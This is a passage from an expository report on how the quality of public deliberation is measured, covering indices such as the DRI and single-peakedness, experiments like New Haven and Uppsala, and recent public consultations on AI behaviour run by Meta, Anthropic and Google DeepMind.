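Somebody has to choose which considerations go into the survey, just as somebody has to write a knowledge quiz. In the residents' example, without the statement about noise, Ana and Ben would have appeared to have identical reasons, and Ben's low ranking of the heat pump would have seemed inexplicable. Omitting that statement would have changed the group's DRI from 0 to −1 before the meeting and from 0.4 to 0.33 after it, more than tripling the rise. One omission matters much less in a survey with 40 statements, but missing a whole side of the debate is still a problem.

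Niemeyer and Veri warn that leaving out a crucial consideration, or including irrelevant ones, can make DRI artificially low. Very general statements can make it artificially high before deliberation, because people easily agree on them. Their remedy is to draw statements from the real public debate and run a series of pilot tests. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) notes that this process has no standard procedure and requires long interviews and extensive media analysis for each new topic. Flechtner's alternative is to have a language model draft statements from a large collection of news articles. This covers more material than a few researchers can read, but it would still miss concerns that newspapers ignore.

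A more basic limitation is that the survey asks people whether they agree with each statement, not whether they regard the opposite view as legitimate or credible. Two residents could have perfectly consistent reasons and preferences while each thought the other's values had no place in the discussion. In the Bloomfield study, the evidence that jurors accepted disputed claims as credible came mainly from what they said during the jury and in interviews afterwards. DRI therefore measures an expected result of meta-consensus, and researchers must check separately whether the meta-consensus exists.

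### Small groups, chance and missing people

The twelve jurors in the Bloomfield jury form 66 pairs, which makes the data look more plentiful than they are. After deliberation, only two jurors still ranked stabilising the slopes first. Every pair with a ranking correlation below 0.6 included one of these two. The other ten still differed somewhat among themselves, but most of the remaining disagreement about the options was between them and these two jurors.

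Personal scores have the same problem. In the residents' example, Chloe changes none of her answers, but her score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after the meeting because Ben has moved away from her. Niemeyer and colleagues analyse personal scores with a statistical model that groups participants by forum. The model allows typical scores to differ between forums, but it does not make the scores within a forum independent. Their safest evidence is therefore that 16 of the 19 forums showed a rise, since each forum is a largely separate test.

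Random answers can also produce a respectable score. If people answered a survey with 40 statements at random, a pair's two correlations would often be close to zero and therefore to each other. Under the simpler formula, such a group would score about 0 on average with four options, 0.13 with five and 0.41 with ten. This doesn't bias a before-and-after comparison that uses the same survey, but it makes comparing scores between forums that ranked different numbers of options risky.

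Francesco Veri, who helped develop the index, proposes a correction in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026). The correction gives less weight to cases in which both correlations are below 0.2. In Veri's simulations, random answers scored 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100 under the standard formula, but 0.13 and −0.09 with the correction. These figures don't transfer directly to the index described above, because Veri correlates each statement with each option across people instead of comparing people in pairs. The printed formula for the correction seems to contain a mistake, since it shrinks the distances of weak cases, which would raise the score instead of lowering it.

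The correction made little difference to most of the real forums Veri tested. In a 16-person forum in the Swiss city of Winterthur, the standard DRI rose from 0.22 to 0.54 and the corrected one from 0.22 to 0.52. The correction mattered more for a Swiss assembly on health costs, where it lowered the starting score from 0.26 to 0.17, although DRI hardly rose under either formula. In *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, a manual for software that computes the index, Umbelino and Veri make the corrected version the default. The software can also compare a group's score with the scores of randomly reshuffled data, which is a better way to judge whether the score could be due to chance than using a fixed threshold.

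Missing respondents are a more serious concern. The 19 forums had 722 participants, but the analysis covers only 387, or 54%. Niemeyer and colleagues found no sign that small forums reported suspiciously large effects, but that check concerns which forums are in the dataset, not who completed the surveys within each forum. If people who lost interest or felt ignored were less likely to finish, the remaining group could look more coherent than the whole forum was.

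In one of the 19 forums, an Australian one on climate change, some of the strongest sceptics left once they realised, with decision-makers in the room, that their views would not prevail. Niemeyer and colleagues report that deliberative reason improved after these sceptics left. They may be right to regard the departure as strategic behaviour by people who were not deliberating well. But a group can always become more consistent by losing the people who don't fit, and an organiser who wanted a higher score would have a reason to let them leave.

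### Reasoning alike and badly

Members of a group can all connect their reasons to their preferences in the same way and still be wrong. Suppose a salesman convinces everyone in the apartment block that heat pumps burn more fossil fuel than old boilers. Ana, who most wants to stop burning fossil fuels, now ranks the repair first and the heat pump last. Chloe, who cares least about this, puts the heat pump first, and Ben also reverses his ranking. If all three are reversing the rankings they held after the meeting, the correlation between any two of them is unchanged, so the group still scores 0.4.

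The DRI compares people with one another and never compares a reason with an option. If everyone swaps the same options in their rankings, no correlation changes, even if the new rankings are absurd. Niemeyer and colleagues say that a strongly negative DRI could occur if partisanship led people to draw inverted conclusions from the same considerations. But that would require some members to invert their conclusions while others did not. A falsehood that misled the whole group in the same way would not change the score.

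They answer that good deliberation should expose such mistakes. Participants have to justify their claims to people who see things differently, and considering everything relevant should help to eliminate views that are coherent but indefensible, such as conspiracy theories. This is a reasonable hope for a diverse group with good information, but a high DRI can't confirm that deliberation worked this way, because a group that never heard the correct facts could score just as well.

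The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups. Niemeyer and Veri report that 43 climate sceptics, surveyed before any deliberation, had a DRI of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for 59 non-sceptics. They attribute the sceptics' lower score to poorer reasoning, but it could also reflect more varied grounds for their views. If the sceptics had all taken their arguments from the same misleading website, their score would probably have been higher.

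Researchers can catch some of these errors by reading the answers instead of relying on the total. In the Bloomfield data, they can see which claims the jurors stopped believing and ask whether the evidence justified the change. Niemeyer and Veri recommend this kind of interpretation alongside the index. But it requires judging the content of the group's views, which a content-neutral score was supposed to make unnecessary.

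## Randomised experiments on causes and inconsistency

A higher score after a Deliberative Poll may have causes other than the discussion. To measure the effect of discussion, researchers need to compare groups that differ only in what they discussed. Random assignment is the most reliable way to create such groups because it tends to even out other differences.

### Two topics in opposite orders

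Farrar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind within the March 2002 New Haven poll on the airport and revenue sharing. They randomly assigned 132 people to sixteen small groups. Eight randomly chosen groups began with the airport, and the other eight with revenue sharing.

On Saturday morning each half discussed its first topic and questioned a panel of experts about it. Before the halves swapped topics, everyone answered the questions from the original telephone interview again. Everyone had already received briefing materials on both topics, with the same number of weeks to read and talk about them at home. Apart from chance differences, the halves differed only in how they had spent the morning. If discussing revenue sharing and questioning experts about it changes opinions, the opinions of the half that had just done so should have changed more.

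One of the study's indices runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when people prefer voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing to full local control. It rose from −0.153 to 0.160 among people who had discussed revenue sharing, and fell from −0.074 to −0.086 among people who had so far discussed only the airport. By the end of the weekend, when both groups had discussed both topics, the index was 0.250 in the first group and 0.232 in the second.

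S, the share of people whose rankings fit the best common line, followed the same pattern on revenue sharing.

| Topic | Which half | S at first interview | S after first topic | S at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Discussed it first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Revenue sharing | Discussed it second | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport | Discussed it first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Airport | Discussed it second | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

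S on revenue sharing rose by 0.31 in one half and 0.21 in the other during the period when each half discussed the topic. Over the same periods, it changed by 0.07 and −0.02 in the half that wasn't discussing it. The Condorcet winner in each half also switched from state incentives to voluntary agreements while that half was discussing revenue sharing.

Farrar and colleagues find it hard to imagine that these differences in S are due to chance. But by a rough calculation from their standard errors, the gap between the two halves' changes is about twice its standard error in both periods, which only just meets the usual test for ruling out chance. Those errors also treat the participants as independent, although people in the same small group heard the same arguments, and there were only eight groups on each side. Chance is still an unlikely explanation because the jump happened twice, at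 different times and in different people.

The airport results look quite different. Support for expanding flights over ending them fell by 0.168 in the half that had discussed the airport in the morning and by 0.085 in the half that hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. S rose by 0.01 in the half that had discussed the airport and by 0.06 in the other. In the second period, S fell slightly in the half that now discussed the airport and rose slightly in the other. Since opinions in both halves had shifted by Saturday lunchtime and then remained stable, Farrar and colleagues think most of this change happened before the weekend, as people read the briefing materials and talked to family and friends.

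They suggest that discussion had less effect on the airport question because the subject was already familiar. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. These counts are a firmer measure of salience than the judgments List and colleagues used for their thirteen issues. But the experiment randomised the order of the topics, not how familiar they were, and the topics also differed in other ways. For example, the airport question had three options instead of four, and its S started much closer to the maximum.

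The sessions also improved scores on the knowledge marker. On two questions about revenue sharing, the half that had just discussed it gained 40 percentage points and the other half gained 6. On two questions about the airport, those who had discussed it gained 16 points and those who hadn't gained 9. Both halves gained about equally on general questions about the region. With only two questions per topic, the sizes of these gains are unreliable, but the difference on revenue sharing is large.

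So the weekend's sessions can raise both knowledge and S. The experiment doesn't show which part of a session is responsible, because people who had not yet discussed a topic had also not yet heard the experts on it. If the experts on revenue sharing made a good case for voluntary agreements, each half might have switched to that option after hearing them, whatever its members said to one another. Farrar and colleagues also point out that requiring each small group to agree on questions for the panel might itself push rankings towards a common line.

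A further experiment could let some participants hear from the experts without joining the small groups. But a Deliberative Poll is also a public consultation, and its organisers want everyone's final opinion to reflect the full process. The New Haven experiment avoided this problem because everyone eventually covered both topics.

### A control group in Uppsala

The best comparison for the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) comes from Uppsala Speaks, a three-day event on what the Swedish city should do about street begging by citizens of other EU countries. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, the organisers recruited people from a regional survey and balanced them by gender, age, education and attitudes.

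Niemeyer and colleagues report an experiment in which two groups deliberated after different kinds of preparation and a control group only answered the questionnaires. DRI rose in both deliberating groups but not in the control group. This is good evidence against the explanation that people became more consistent because they answered the same questionnaire twice or because of something in the news.

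The Uppsala study is weaker evidence about the effect of discussion than the New Haven one. Niemeyer and colleagues do not explain how people were allocated to groups, so it is safer to treat the study as a controlled comparison than as a randomised experiment. They also report that people who wanted direct influence were less inclined to take part, because the event offered little of it. The control group received neither information nor discussion, so the comparison tests the event as a whole rather than discussion alone. DRI rose more in the group with the more thorough preparation, which included mindfulness training, but there was only one group of each kind, so the difference may have arisen because that group's members got on better.

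### Before the jury sat down to talk

The jury on the Bloomfield Track, the Australian rainforest road, helps separate the effects of information from those of discussion, though it had no random assignment or control group. Its twelve members answered a questionnaire at the start, at the end, and once in between. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer report that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They call what happened in the first phase "deliberation within", in which people weigh arguments in their own heads, partly by imagining what others would say.

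One objection is that the information phase came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that the changes were neither steady nor all in one direction, so time alone probably does not explain them. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) adds evidence from Canadian citizens' assemblies that held discussions both before and after the information sessions. Information had the most influence there too, although it did not come first.

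The larger difficulty is that the jurors talked a lot during the information phase. The timetable in *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) includes four jury sessions, totalling about four hours, before the middle questionnaire. The jurors also had up to 20 minutes to confer between each witness's presentation and their questions. The last day, which counted as the discussion phase, had under eight hours of sessions, and the jurors spent part of that time writing a report. The study therefore compares a phase of listening and a fair amount of discussion with a later phase of discussion and a fair amount of drafting.

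Some of the change probably came from neither the information nor the discussion. On the first day the jurors visited the road and stood on its steepest stretch, which had been newly concreted through the rainforest. One juror, known as Koda, later said, "I didn't really learn much new but the site visit was good". The visit had made Koda think that local access wasn't a good enough reason to damage the area. A knowledge quiz or a transcript of the discussion would not have shown this change.

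Thompson and colleagues measured opinions at more stages in three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in the Scottish towns of Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy in 2013 and 2014. The 47 jurors answered questionnaires at the start, after a day of evidence, after a break of two or three weeks, and after a day of discussion. The table shows their average opinions, where higher numbers are more favourable to wind power.

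| Opinions about | Jurors | Start | After evidence | After the break | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power in general (−12 to 12) | All | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |
| Wind farms nearby (−14 to 14) | All | 0.17 | −2.19 | −2.00 | −2.53 |
| Planning of wind farms (−14 to 14) | All | 3.85 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Wind power in general | Helensburgh | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
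| Wind farms nearby | Helensburgh | −1.29 | −6.93 | −6.93 | −5.93 |
| Planning of wind farms | Helensburgh | 1.36 | −3.50 | −5.36 | −5.71 |

On all three scales, at least three quarters of the overall change happened on the day of evidence. People moving in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the discussion day may have changed more minds than the table shows. But the result agrees with Bloomfield, and here the researchers could see that the break between the two days made little difference on average.

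However, the effect of the information apparently depended on where jurors lived and who else was in the room. In Helensburgh, where a company was proposing a wind farm, jurors' average support for wind power fell by about seven points on the day of evidence. These 14 jurors, out of 47 in total, accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. In Aberfeldy, which already had a large wind farm nearby, jurors followed the same programme, but their average fell by only about one point.

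Thompson and colleagues also cite one study with the opposite result. In Ireland in 2011, a control group received the same information packs as the members of a mini-public but did not discuss them, and its opinions changed less. Reading a pack at home differs from hearing and questioning witnesses, though, and people who expect to defend their views in front of others may read more carefully. Bloomfield's jurors knew throughout that they would have a discussion, and their "deliberation within" may have depended on that.

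### Group polarisation

Discussion can change people's views for reasons that have little to do with good arguments. When people who already lean the same way talk to each other, they tend to end up leaning further that way. They hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they don't want to seem half-hearted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "the law of group polarization" and presented it as a problem for deliberative democracy.

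*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in Colorado in which 63 people discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They met in ten small groups, with liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions. The results therefore weaken the argument by Niemeyer and colleagues that private questionnaires leave people with no reason to conform, because people can adopt a group's view without wanting anything from the group.

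Polarisation could raise all four markers. A like-minded group might learn many facts that favour its side, settle on one way of describing the issue, and drop opinions that didn't fit. As its members' rankings became more alike, S would rise, and so would DRI if their reasons converged to a matching degree. Someone looking only at the scores could not tell such a group from one that had listened to both sides.

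Deliberative Polls try to prevent this with mixed groups, trained moderators and balanced materials. The best-known test is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and that they disliked each other less afterwards. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving government bonds to poor children at birth fell from 62% to 21%.

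The control group makes it unlikely that national events caused these changes. It cannot fully rule out that people willing to spend a long weekend on politics were unusually open to persuasion. Still, the two parties did not move apart, which is evidence against the view that political discussion inevitably polarises people.

A randomised study reviewed by Thompson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Kevin Esterling and co-authors randomly assigned 2,793 people to tables of about eight at 19 American town-hall meetings. Random seating matters because people normally choose whom they talk to, which makes it hard to tell whether their companions influenced them or already agreed with them. The researchers concluded that arguments, not ideological polarisation, had changed participants' opinions. Other experiments in the review suggest that facilitators help prevent polarisation, though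 one found that greater knowledge can make individuals more extreme.

The Scottish juries show how difficult it is to diagnose polarisation in a single group. Summarising the project, Escobar (2015) reports that juries with a range of perspectives moderated their views, while a less diverse jury moved strongly in the direction it already leaned, against wind farms. Only Helensburgh moved so strongly, but its jurors began slightly in favour of wind farms on the planning scale and finished clearly against, so their average position on that subject reversed rather than becoming more extreme. Their opinions of wind power in general also initially varied more than those of either other jury. Most of the change came on the day the witnesses gave evidence, so the witnesses may explain it better than group pressure does.

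### Whether contradictions disappear

S and DRI both compare people with one another. As Farrar and colleagues note, S describes the pattern of rankings across a group, not necessarily how any one person's thinking is organised. Research on inconsistency instead examines whether people stop contradicting themselves.

In a famous 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to combat a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. With the options described this way, 72% of people chose the certain one. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Since only the wording differed, many people would evidently have answered differently if they had read the other version.

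James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested whether discussion removes such framing effects. More than 550 participants were randomly assigned a wording and a setting for problems of this type. Wording had its usual influence on those who answered alone. Others talked in small groups first. The effect largely vanished in groups where some members had read one wording and some the other, but it persisted more in groups whose members had all read the same version. Where wording still influenced people, it also made them more confident in their answers.

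This is some of the strongest evidence that discussion makes preferences less arbitrary, and Niemeyer and colleagues cite it when they argue that experts' framing does not drive the rise in DRI. But the framing effect also largely disappeared among people who read the opposing wording without discussing it, so a mixed group may help mainly because someone in it has seen the other version.

A framing effect can also disappear without good reasoning. If everyone in a mixed group copied whoever spoke first, members who had read about lives saved would give the same answers, on average, as members who had read about deaths. The gap between 72% and 22% would close even though nobody had thought about the disease.

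The evidence on attitude constraint, which is how strongly a person's answers to related questions are linked, is less encouraging. Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A Different Take on the Deliberative Poll*, examined whether constraint rose in five British Deliberative Polls. Despite a weekend of learning about the issues and discussing them, constraint increased only for some sets of attitudes, with no consistent pattern. This was a before-and-after study, not an experiment, so even a clear rise could have had several causes.

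That result is evidence against the claim that deliberation reliably makes people more consistent in Converse's sense. It is weaker evidence against deliberation itself, because learning can reduce constraint for good reasons. In the apartment block, residents who want to cut emissions may at first accept higher charges, while those who want low charges oppose spending on the climate. If they learn that a heat pump would pay for itself in ten years, some may want both lower charges and lower emissions. Their answers to the two questions will then be harder to predict from each other, but their views will be no more contradictory than before.

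People's judgments can also depend on the order in which they consider cases. In two moral puzzles, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just thought about the push.

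*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as other academics, even though philosophers have trained for years in comparing such cases. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on the issues in question or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case did not reduce the effects.

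The study tested thinking alone during a short delay, not discussion, and trolley problems may be unusually hard to settle. It still undermines the common assumption that irrelevant details no longer influence people once they know more and take time to think.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had more success by showing people where they had contradicted themselves. Economists regard certain rules, or axioms, as requirements of rational choice. One is transitivity, which says that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the researchers first asked participants which of these rules they wanted to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries with real money at stake. If a choice broke a rule that a participant had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict, and the participant could change the choice, give up the rule,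 or leave both as they were.

Most participants endorsed the rules, and many of those who had broken one changed their choices to fit it. They could have abandoned the rule instead, so we can reasonably conclude that they saw their original choice as a mistake. This is a better argument for improvement than a rise in constraint, because the participants themselves supplied the standard.

Removing a contradiction, however, doesn't determine what someone should prefer. A person who prefers coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal can become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences, each of which produces a different favourite. Which preference people reverse may depend on how the researcher presents the conflict. Lotteries also have known prizes and probabilities, whereas residents choosing a boiler may not know whether two of their opinions conflict.

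### Thinking alone and talking together

People seem to do better when they face the particular consideration they had missed, whether it comes from a neighbour, a witness or a page of text. Philosophers who paused to reflect remained inconsistent, but participants in the lottery experiment corrected themselves without talking to anybody. Druckman's mixed groups overcame the effects of wording, but so did individuals who read the opposing version. These studies therefore don't support simply ranking group discussion above private reflection.

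If that is right, the main advantage of a group is practical. A researcher can point out a contradiction in a choice between lotteries because the rules and options are known in advance, but nobody can list everything each resident has overlooked about the boiler. A tenant who sleeps next to the boiler room will mention the noise even if nobody anticipated it. This requires such a person to be in the room and the others to listen, which is why like-minded groups do so much worse.

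A direct test would give everyone the same briefing, witnesses and questionnaires, then randomly assign them either to discuss the topic in small groups or to spend the same amount of time alone writing down the arguments on each side. For a fair comparison, the people working alone should also expect to have to justify their answers. Neither earlier experiment made this comparison. The New Haven experiment compared people who had covered a topic with people who hadn't, and the Uppsala control group only filled in questionnaires.

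Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, doubts that any realistic experiment could capture the full complexity of deliberative theory. Random assignment is best at isolating one component of deliberation at a time, but the components may work only in combination. For instance, discussion might add little for people who have learned nothing beforehand, and expert evidence might have less effect on people who don't expect to discuss it. An experiment can detect such combinations by varying both components, but it then needs many more groups. Even the New Haven experiment, with 132 people, had only eight groups in each condition.

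### How long the effects last

Researchers usually take the second measurement as the event ends, when the arguments are fresh and participants are still together. They collected the final scores in New Haven, Uppsala and Bloomfield at this point. Even with later measurements, the New Haven experiment could not have tracked the effect of discussing revenue sharing for long, because by Saturday evening every participant had discussed it and there was no comparison group.

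In the Scottish juries, the average on each scale fell by between 2.2 and 3.1 points on the day of evidence, then moved by about 0.2 points or less over the two or three weeks before the day of discussion. The change therefore lasted at least that long, although the jurors knew they were coming back and had received a handbook and written answers from the witnesses in the meantime. In Europolis, some changes had begun to fade after about two months.

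The organisers of America in One Room followed up with participants and the control group about a year later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups differed in how they intended to vote in the 2020 election and in how they voted. It attributes the difference to greater political engagement, which the weekend seems to have prompted. That is a striking effect for a few days of discussion, but political engagement is not one of the four markers. People who follow politics more closely for a year will keep meeting new arguments, many of them from their own party, which could make their rankings either more or less orderly.

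## What public consultations on AI have measured

AI companies have started to ask the public how their products should behave. Meta has done this mainly through Deliberative Polls run with James Fishkin's lab at Stanford, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried other methods. All of these projects collect value inputs, which are preferences meant to shape how an AI system behaves. Their definitions of success differ widely, and knowledge is the only one of the four markers that appears in the results below.

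### Three forums in late 2025

In October 2025 Stanford held a national deliberation on AI that makes decisions about people, for instance at work, in health care and in housing. Participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law, the Consumer AI Act. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. With only 52 participants, percentages for the Colorado group have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so only large differences between Colorado and the rest of the country would show up. The lab's summary gives the topics but no results.

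A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for high-risk medical or financial ones. They were more open to autonomous agents if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language. Meta's account and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describe these findings in words, without quiz scores or control-group results, so it is unclear which views came from the deliberation and which people already held.

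The third event, Meta's forum on AI wearables, has much fuller results. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI that can record what the wearer sees. Before the event they could question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 56.5% did. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports the share who answered each of five factual questions correctly.

| Question | Before | After | Gain (points) |
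|---|---|---|---|
| What is frontier AI? | 51.2% | 78.7% | 27.5 |
| What are AI wearables? | 46.1% | 60.3% | 14.1 |
| What are hallucinations in a language model? | 38.4% | 55.0% | 16.6 |
| How do AI models learn? | 40.0% | 47.2% | 7.2 |
| What kind of data do language models use? | 12.0% | 13.4% | 1.4 |

The average gain is about 13 points, compared with 22 in the polls that List and colleagues studied. The lab concludes that participants learned definitions but did not necessarily understand how AI works. This gap is serious because the survey also asked people whether they would share their own data for AI research, and the proportion who knew what data these models use barely rose.

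Some opinions changed a lot. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and support for having no rules in public places fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

Other shifts are smaller than they look. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59.2% to 67.9%, but the share without an opinion fell from 10.7% to 1.7%, and the average rating did not change significantly. Similarly, S rose in the Texas electricity polls partly because more people had a favourite.

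A control group also answered both surveys, but the lab's report compares the two groups only before the event. The opinion changes and knowledge gains it reports are therefore simple before-and-after differences.

### What the control groups showed in 2023

Meta's October 2023 forum shows why the control group's later answers matter. At the forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, including how humanlike they should be and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares how the participants' answers changed with how the answers of 1,108 people who only filled in the surveys changed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) later reused the American results to judge how language models influence people's views.

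One proposal was that a chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role. American participants' average support rose by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 10, a statistically significant change. But the control group's support also rose, by 0.30, and the difference between the two changes was not significant. Without the control figures, the participants' increase would have looked like an effect of deliberation.

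The comparison covers 36 questions in each of four countries, or 144 tests. The change among participants differed significantly from the change in the control group in 30 of them: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, so the forum changed some opinions, though it had no detectable effect on most questions.

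Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also considered judgments, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This may be right, but opinions would also stay the same if nobody had listened. Evidence on the other three markers could help distinguish these cases. For example, if people's reasons and preferences fitted together better afterwards, the discussion would at least have had some effect on their thinking.

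Uneven participation also weakens the control comparison. The organisers invited some of the people who had expressed interest and kept the rest as controls. Only 39% of the invited group took part to the end, compared with 74% of the controls, who had much less to do. As with America in One Room, those who came may have been unusually open to persuasion.

The average score on five quiz questions rose by about 4 points in Brazil, 9 in Spain and the United States, and 11 in Germany. Chang and colleagues report these scores for participants only, and the briefing materials contained every answer. Participants also learned some things on their own between the two surveys, as the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points.

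Meta held another forum in October 2024 on how AI agents should interact with people and how proactive and personalised they should be. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports support for agents that remember earlier conversations, if users know about it and can control it.

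### Votes, endorsement and satisfaction

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the project as gathering 1,000 people to draft a constitution for AI, meaning a list of principles for a model to follow. The participants voted on short statements and could add their own on Polis, an online platform, but did not meet to write a constitution. Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from the statements with broad support.

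Public consultations on AI have measured success by votes. A single round of voting cannot show whether most people support a statement after careful thought or as a first reaction.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for wording that people who disagree can all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which a 2024 study tested on groups of up to five:

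1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The group members rank the selected drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, which people rank again before choosing between the original winner and the revised one.

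Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. But this is a rise in substantive agreement, which List and colleagues distinguished from agreement on what an issue is about. A group could become less divided because its members understood one another's reasons, or because they read a fluently written statement and concluded that they had never really disagreed.

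Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the system, acknowledge its limits. The original design did not address the quality of the information behind people's opinions. Participants never talk to one another, which protects them from social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust. The model that predicts rankings may also work less well for people who don't write in standard English. In large groups, a system that aims for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

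Everyone in the apartment block could endorse the statement that the heating should be reliable, affordable and as clean as possible. The statement would score very well, but it would not help the residents choose among their three options.

A later project at Google DeepMind had a similar problem. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents interview simulated people and then negotiate a policy on their behalf. In 1,000 such deliberations, the agents agreed at the earliest possible point, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers therefore switched to a task in which a fixed budget was divided among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. Simulated people may be easier to please than real ones, but the result is still a reason not to treat endorsement of a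 text as a demanding test.

The main experiment involved 746 real people. Each went through three processes in random order, on topics chosen at random from six about AI safety. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an AI agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself.

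On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated taking part directly and sending an agent about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues say that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly. That matches one questionnaire, but the same calculation gives 58% when people compared the three processes side by side and 40% for ratings they gave during the discussions.

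Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their divisions changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is good evidence that taking part changes people's views more than being represented does. The size of the changes is less informative because there was no control group.

Ratings of satisfaction and fairness can also miss faults in the process. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, people got a final budget closer to their wishes if they told their agent to write more or cooperate less. Speaking later also helped, although the first speaker had the advantage in simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. A participant could therefore be satisfied with an outcome that depended more on the length of the messages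 than on the arguments in them.

### The four markers side by side

In the table, a dash means the main published account has no such score. A question mark means it is unclear from the public summary whether the organisers measured it.

| Project | Main measure | Knowledge | Single-peakedness | Agreement on what the issue is about | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | Opinion change against a control group | +4 to +11 points | – | – | – |
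| Meta forum on AI agents, 2024 | Opinions after deliberation | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| National deliberation, 2025 | Opinions compared with a control group | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Industry forum on AI agents, 2025 | Opinions after deliberation | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Meta forum on AI wearables, 2025 | Opinion change | +13 points | – | – | – |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Votes on statements | – | – | – | – |
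| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Endorsement of a group statement | – | – | – | – |
| Pluralistic agents, 2026 | Satisfaction and fairness | – | – | – | – |

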